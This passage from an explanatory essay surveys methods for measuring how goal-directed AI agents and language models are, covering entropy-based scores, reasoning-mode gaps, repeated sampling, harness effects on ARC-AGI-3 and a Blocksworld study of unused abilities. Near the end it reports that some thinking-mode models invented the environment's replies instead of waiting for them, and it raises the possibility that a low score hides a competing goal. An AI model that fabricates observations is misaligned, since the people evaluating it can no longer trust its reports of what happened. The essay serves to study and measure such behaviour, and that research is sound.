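Another approach is to ask how strongly an agent's behavior points toward a given goal without first measuring its competence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a chosen goal, the calculation has three steps:

1. For every average level of success that is possible, find the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible.
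2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the agent's actions.
3. Subtract the log-probability that random guessing gives those actions, on average, from the log-probability that this policy gives them.

The policies in the first step cover every level of competence, from the best possible play to the worst. For a single decision, they are noisily rational policies with different values of β.

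In an example by MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its moves has an average log-probability of −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

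The score still depends on competence. When MacDermott and colleagues replaced more and more of an optimal agent's actions with random ones in a small grid world, its score fell toward zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent barely cares about the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it.

A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable from the goal. This is another example of the reversed pair. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. Using this signed score with the gap gives an informative result for the first case of the invented example. The table shows the agent's score for the expected goal, under which Y is the right action.

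| Simulations | Y chosen | Signed goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 20% | −0.19 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.49 |

Judged by its raw policy alone, the agent appears to work against the expected goal, but with search it appears to pursue that goal fairly reliably. This reversal is evidence that the raw policy's preference for X was a mistake, subject to the same doubts about whose values guided the search.

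The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in the grid world from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, optimal agents scored lower for reaching it, because many policies would succeed by chance. The variables used to define the goal matter too. As with the player who wanted exactly this move, any agent that always takes the same action in the same state can get the highest possible score for a goal defined by its own actions.

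In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective. One objection is that it doesn't distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that does not. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero for any goal the agent cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that no behavior could score higher in that case. The score is better understood as a measure of evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

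Their objection about how precisely to define a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that walks to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and its behavior in one grid fits all three. The KataGo tests had the same problem, because search recovered much more of the raw policy's shortfall when the goal was defined as any winning move than when it was defined as the best move.

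The problem is harder when there are other agents. Suppose that two mice compete for the cheese and the first walks away from it. The second cannot tell whether the first is bluffing to get the cheese or has made a mistake because of a poor sense of smell. To decide, the second mouse has to model how the first reasons, including how the first models the second. MacDermott and colleagues' method treats other agents as part of a fixed environment, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that known ways of lifting this restriction quickly become infeasible to compute.

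Looking inside the agent may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. They take this as a sign that networks do not store goals in a recognizable form. The experiment is a narrow test of that claim because it used only the raw weights. In the Sokoban studies, researchers used probes to read much of an agent's plan from its activations while it was acting, though a plan is not the same as a goal.

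Rajcic and Søgaard accept that scores of this kind can be useful in practice if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them only where those assumptions are reasonable. They also discuss a partial remedy for confusing an agent's goals with its abilities, which is to first measure what the agent can do and then ask how much of that ability it uses for a given task. Researchers have tried this with language models.

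## Measuring the gap in language models

Two methods can compare what a language model does with what it could do. The first follows the method used for game programs and compares the model's immediate answer with its answer after more computation. The second measures the model's abilities on small tasks, then works out how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully.

For the comparison with more computation, the parts of a game program correspond roughly to these parts of a language model:

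| Game program | Language model |
|---|---|
| Raw policy | An answer without written reasoning |
| Search-improved policy | An answer after written reasoning, a choice among several attempts, or the result of a tree search |
| Search budget | The number of tokens, attempts or tree positions |
| Value estimate | The *selector*, such as a vote, a set of tests or a model that scores attempts |
| Rules of the game | Often nothing exact, though a computer can run code and check formal proofs |

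Written reasoning is text the model produces before its answer and can build on. In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same question many times and a selector picks one answer. An explicit search builds a tree, as AlphaZero does, but with partial or complete answers in place of board positions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A chess search follows exact rules, but written reasoning usually has none to check its steps against. The model both produces and judges each step, so a false belief can survive any amount of reasoning. In this respect, written reasoning is more like the Sokoban network's thinking steps than a tree search. As with that network, a better answer after reasoning is good evidence of an ability that the model did not use in its immediate answer.

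Repeated sampling and explicit search require a selector, which may have information that the model lacks. If a stronger model picks the best of 20 attempts, part of the improvement comes from the stronger model.

The raw policy is also harder to define. A chess network chooses a move in one pass, but a language model needs a pass for every token, and each pass can use the earlier tokens. An answer of 100 tokens can therefore contain some reasoning even if the observer has turned reasoning off. To get close to a single pass, the observer has to ask for a single word or number.

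Language models may also differ from AlphaGo Zero in how they are trained. AlphaGo Zero's raw policy learned to imitate its search, but a language model rewarded only for the answers it gives after reasoning does not learn to produce those answers immediately. It may therefore be unusually weak when the observer forbids it to reason, and the large gap would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The right reference for a model that normally reasons, or a program that normally searches, is the same system with a larger budget.

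### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Some language models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off, so an observer can compare the two modes with the same weights. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B on four kinds of task: household chores in a text simulation, spreadsheet editing, and customer requests for a telecom company and for a shop. In a third condition, the models had reasoning turned off but received a *skill*, 40 to 130 lines of written advice about that kind of task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

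| Model and task | Non-thinking | Thinking | Gap | Non-thinking with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, household | 56.7 | 71.3 | 14.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 44.7 | 61.3 | 16.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, telecom | 19.2 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 32.5 | 35.0 | 2.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, household | 82.7 | 77.3 | −5.4 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, spreadsheets | 64.0 | 56.0 | −8.0 | 67.3 |
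| Qwen3.6-27B, telecom | 88.3 | 93.3 | 5.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, shop | 60.0 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 55.8 |

Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The 2.5-point gap on the shop tasks, for example, amounts to one task in 40.

Thinking helped GPT-5.4-mini considerably on three kinds of task, but Qwen3.6-27B did worse with it on two. On the household tasks, the skill raised the success rate of Qwen's non-thinking mode by 15.3 points, so that mode had fallen short by at least that much. Using Qwen's thinking mode as the reference could have hidden this shortfall, because the measured gap would have been negative.

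On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini wrote an average of 952 tokens per task without thinking and 3,723 with it. Even the non-thinking mode was not strictly an immediate answer, because the model worked over about 27 turns and saw the result of each action before choosing the next. A wrong first action therefore did not necessarily ruin the task, whereas a wrong first move can ruin an attempt at a chess puzzle.

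Singh and colleagues produced a skill by giving a coding agent the records of 35 to 50 training tasks. The agent looked for common failures and wrote rules to prevent them. It ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 5. Producing a skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44, and the non-thinking model could then use it on every later task. For GPT-5.4-mini, the skill closed 55% of the gap on the telecom tasks and 68% on the spreadsheet tasks, and it beat the thinking mode on the other two sets of tasks.

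Singh and colleagues describe reasoning as deep search within one task, which the model must repeat each time. They describe the skill as wide search across many tasks, which happens once. The skill is therefore a form of amortization, although it stores the results in the prompt instead of the network's weights. Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps on the telecom and spreadsheet tasks to problems that vary too much for fixed advice to solve.

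One household task asked for a cool tomato in the microwave. Run without thinking, GPT-5.4-mini put the uncooled tomato in the microwave, then looked around repeatedly until it ran out of turns. With the skill's advice that words such as "cool" call for an action, the model cooled the tomato in the fridge and finished the task. Across all tasks of this type, the share in which the model skipped the required change fell from 35.9% to 11.5% with the skill. This suggests that most of the omissions came from misunderstanding rather than indifference, since the advice changed the model's behavior without changing the assigned goal.

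The skill's success does not show that the model already knew the advice in the skill. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the advice, and the records contained information about what worked in each simulation. The advice also varied with the records. When the coding agent also saw records from the thinking mode, the new skill raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the shop tasks from 40.8% to 45.8% but lowered it on the spreadsheets from 56.0% to 46.0%. The agent wrote each skill only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

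### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is an upper limit on what choosing among those attempts can achieve, because reaching it requires a selector that recognizes a correct answer whenever one appears.

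A long run of failures is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. By the same formula, a model with a 1% success rate has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-32B had failed all 128 attempts. Given 128 new attempts at each, the model solved 19.0% of the problems.

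The researchers then trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to suggest up to ten approaches to each problem. They kept the larger model's weights fixed and divided its 128 attempts among the suggestions. With this help, the larger model solved 39.2% of the problems. The improvement is 20.2 points, but it would appear to be 39.2 points if measured from the original score of zero.

Suggestions written for other problems raised the score only to 23.9%, so most of the benefit came from advice that fitted the problem. The larger model could evidently carry out solutions that it seldom found on its own. However, the smaller model had learned which suggestions worked by using a grader that had the correct answers, so the search included outside information. Even with the suggestions, a single attempt succeeded only 2.2% of the time on average, so the model would rarely have given the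 right answer without a good way to choose among its attempts.

The settings for ordinary sampling also affect the gap. An earlier method for generating suggestions had appeared to beat plain repeated sampling. But plain sampling had been limited to choosing each token from the most probable ones that together held half of the probability, which made its attempts very similar. Labiad and colleagues raised the limit to 95%, also allowed more randomness, and used the same settings for both methods. They tested 25 pairs of models, one to make suggestions and one to answer, and the earlier method did slightly worse than plain sampling in 24 of them.

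### Different ways to spend the same budget

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several ways of using extra computation across eight open models. The tests included GPQA-Diamond's science questions and three sets of AIME mathematics problems. *Majority voting* takes the most common answer from eight attempts. One variant counts only the shortest attempts, and another counts only the longest. *Beam search* extends several partial answers at once and keeps those the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 for four of the models.

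| Model | Beam search | Majority vote | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Each of the 30 problems in the set is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little, but the 50-point difference for Qwen3-235B-Instruct is far too large to dismiss. Across all the tests, its beam search used about 33,000 tokens per question and its majority vote about 36,000, so the number of tokens is not the main reason for the difference.

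Larger beams did not help on these tests and often reduced accuracy. One likely reason is that beam search ranks partial answers by the model's own probabilities, like a chess search that uses the raw policy without a value estimate. If the model gives a mistake a high probability, a wider beam adds no evidence against it.

Longer attempts were also more accurate in some models and less accurate in others. On the harder problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its shorter attempts and 48% of its longer ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its shorter attempts and 45% of its longer ones. Models generally write more on harder problems, so Agarwal and colleagues compared long and short attempts only on problems that had both. But the models determined the length of each attempt, so these figures do not show how accuracy would change if someone made a model stop earlier or continue for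 longer.

The study's results show how much the reference can vary. They don't show the size of the gap between an immediate answer and any of these methods, because no condition had the models answer immediately.

### Tree search and the choice of selector

Programming is closer to a board game, because a computer can run each program to check whether it works. *Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) used Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each step in the tree was a complete program, and its reward was the share of tests it passed.

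| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 27.4% |
| Up to 20 separate attempts, checked by tests | 37.7% |
| Tree search | 37.1% |
| Tree search with temporary weight changes | 49.7% |

With fixed weights, tree search solved 9.7 percentage points more of the problems than a direct attempt, but no more than repeated sampling. In the last row, the program also trains briefly on each problem, using the test results to adjust a small set of extra weights that it discards before the next problem. The 49.7% is therefore the score of a system that learns during the task, and not all of it is due to the original network.

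When there are no tests to run, another model can score the attempts. Jiao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME problems, changing only the scoring model.

| Scoring model | Correct answers | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline without the method) | 20.9% | – |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 28.4% | 7.5 |
| RRM-7B | 32.3% | 11.4 |
| RRM-32B | 35.1% | 14.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 35.8% | 14.9 |
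| GPT-5 | 36.2% | 15.3 |

The scores guided both the search and the temporary training. The gain was about twice as large when GPT-5 did the scoring as when Qwen3-8B scored its own work, so about half of the larger gain depended on having a better judge than the model itself. The self-scored result is a better estimate of the model's own competence, although it still includes the effect of the temporary weight changes.

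An outside selector also adds a separate standard of success, as the official reward did in the CoinRun example. This limits what we can learn about the model's goals from the comparison.

### How the harness changes the gap

A *harness*, or scaffold, is the software that presents a task to a model, carries out the model's actions and controls what it can see of its earlier work. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover each game's rules and aim. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

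OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on these games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used *compaction*, which summarizes a long history. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

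OpenAI has an interest in settings that favor its models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports ARC Prize's tests on a separate set of games that is not fully public. ARC Prize used two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction.

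| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

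The gap between no reasoning effort and maximum effort is 27.5 points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. The model already scored 96.7% without reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, so there was almost no room for improvement. An observer who saw only one of these gaps might conclude that the model relies heavily on reasoning or that it hardly needs it, depending on the harness.

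The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. The fair comparison, with both at maximum effort, is 62.7% with 98.6%. Comparisons between models can also be unfair when the harnesses differ. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

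With the Standard harness, Astra scored half as much with low reasoning effort as with none. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as reasoning time increases, but Astra's score fell before it rose. Someone who tested only the two lowest settings would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

The effort setting does not measure total computation, since with both harnesses the runs at maximum effort cost the least and those with effort set to "none" cost the most. This is probably because better plans needed fewer actions, which saved more than the extra reasoning cost. The model could also write useful text at the "none" setting. Astra kept compact notes on the rules of a game, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans, which can partly replace written reasoning.

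Which harness to use depends on the purpose of the measurement. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with features its developer designed for it. An observer explaining a particular agent's actions needs the harness that agent uses. If the agent loses its reasoning after each action, an odd action may result from forgetting, and a reference that keeps its reasoning would overstate what the agent could have known.

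In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to plan fights and predict the guards' patrols. It had in effect built an explicit search. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In such a test, the model decides what to search and for how long, so the observer no longer sets the search budget directly.

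### Estimating ability from smaller tasks

Extra computation shows what a model can do with more resources, but a model may also fail to use the resources it already has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is:

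goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

The *full-use result* is the best average result that an agent with the same abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. A negative score means it does worse than random, and a score above 1 means the researchers have misjudged its abilities. An agent can score 1 without performing perfectly, because the full-use result is limited by the agent's abilities.

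The researchers tested this in Blocksworld, a text environment in which a model stacks blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. For an 8-centimeter block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 centimeters, while the average of four readings is typically off by 0.4 centimeters.

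To estimate the full-use result, Everitt and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of one block, with no other task, and record its errors.
2. Take the true block heights from a tower-building trial and add a randomly chosen error from the first step to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat the simulation 10,000 times and take the average.

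With three blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 centimeters, and a tower of the two tallest averages 16.25. Suppose a model's errors on the single-block task imply that its towers would average 16 if it fully used its ability to measure, but they actually average 15.6. Its goal-directedness is (15.6 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 0.6. Of the 0.65-centimeter shortfall from perfect play, 0.25 comes from the limits of the model's ability to measure and 0.40 from not using that ability fully.

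Three other tasks used the same approach. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and the researchers separately tested how well it could list the possible arrangements, evaluate them and pick the best. In another, the model also had to build the towers, and the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurements.

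Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, though both appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measurement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

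The models failed most clearly at measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking them. The researchers found that longer conversations did not explain the drop in measurement quality. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

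Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the instructions told it to "really go for it", but they still fell far short of the full-use result. Telling it that its answer did not matter made the towers worse.

A search-based reference assumes that more computation, together with the agent's own values or a selector, leads to better choices. The sub-task method instead assumes that the model knows how to combine the parts of a task, and that it uses its abilities at least as fully on small tasks as on large ones. If a model is careless on the small tasks too, its full-use result will be too low and its measured goal-directedness too high. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always understood the general approach, but on three of the four tasks some needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the best.

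The sub-task method needs no simulator or selector when the model acts, but it does need the right answers to the sub-tasks, such as the true heights of the blocks. It also works only for tasks that divide naturally into parts. A search can work on tasks that do not, but it may miss an error that it shares with the immediate answer.

The methods also detect different failures. The models in Blocksworld could reason in writing before each action and measure again at any time, so their low scores came from not using an option they had rather than from a limit on computation. Everitt and colleagues tried to include models with a built-in thinking mode, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to score.

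A low score still doesn't show why a model did poorly. A model trained to keep its answers short, for example, might stop measuring early. Because the score covers only the goal in the prompt, an observer can't use it to tell carelessness from a competing goal. Changing how many actions the model needs to take its measurements could help. If one action returned twenty readings of every block and the model then built the best tower it could, a preference for brevity would be a more plausible explanation for the low score than an inability to use the readings.

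### What to report

A measured gap for a language model is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **Model and prompt:** the exact version, the instructions in both conditions and the sampling settings, with evidence that the version without extra computation had a fair chance.
- **Budget:** the tokens, attempts or effort level allowed for each answer, and the total actually used over the whole task.
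- **Selector:** what chooses the final answer, and whether it has access to the correct answers or to the tests that decide the score.
- **Outside information:** any tools, hints, written skills or other models, and any training that takes place during the task.
- **Harness:** what the model can see of its earlier actions, notes and reasoning.
- **Whole curve:** the score at every budget tested, with its uncertainty, including any point where more reasoning made the result worse.
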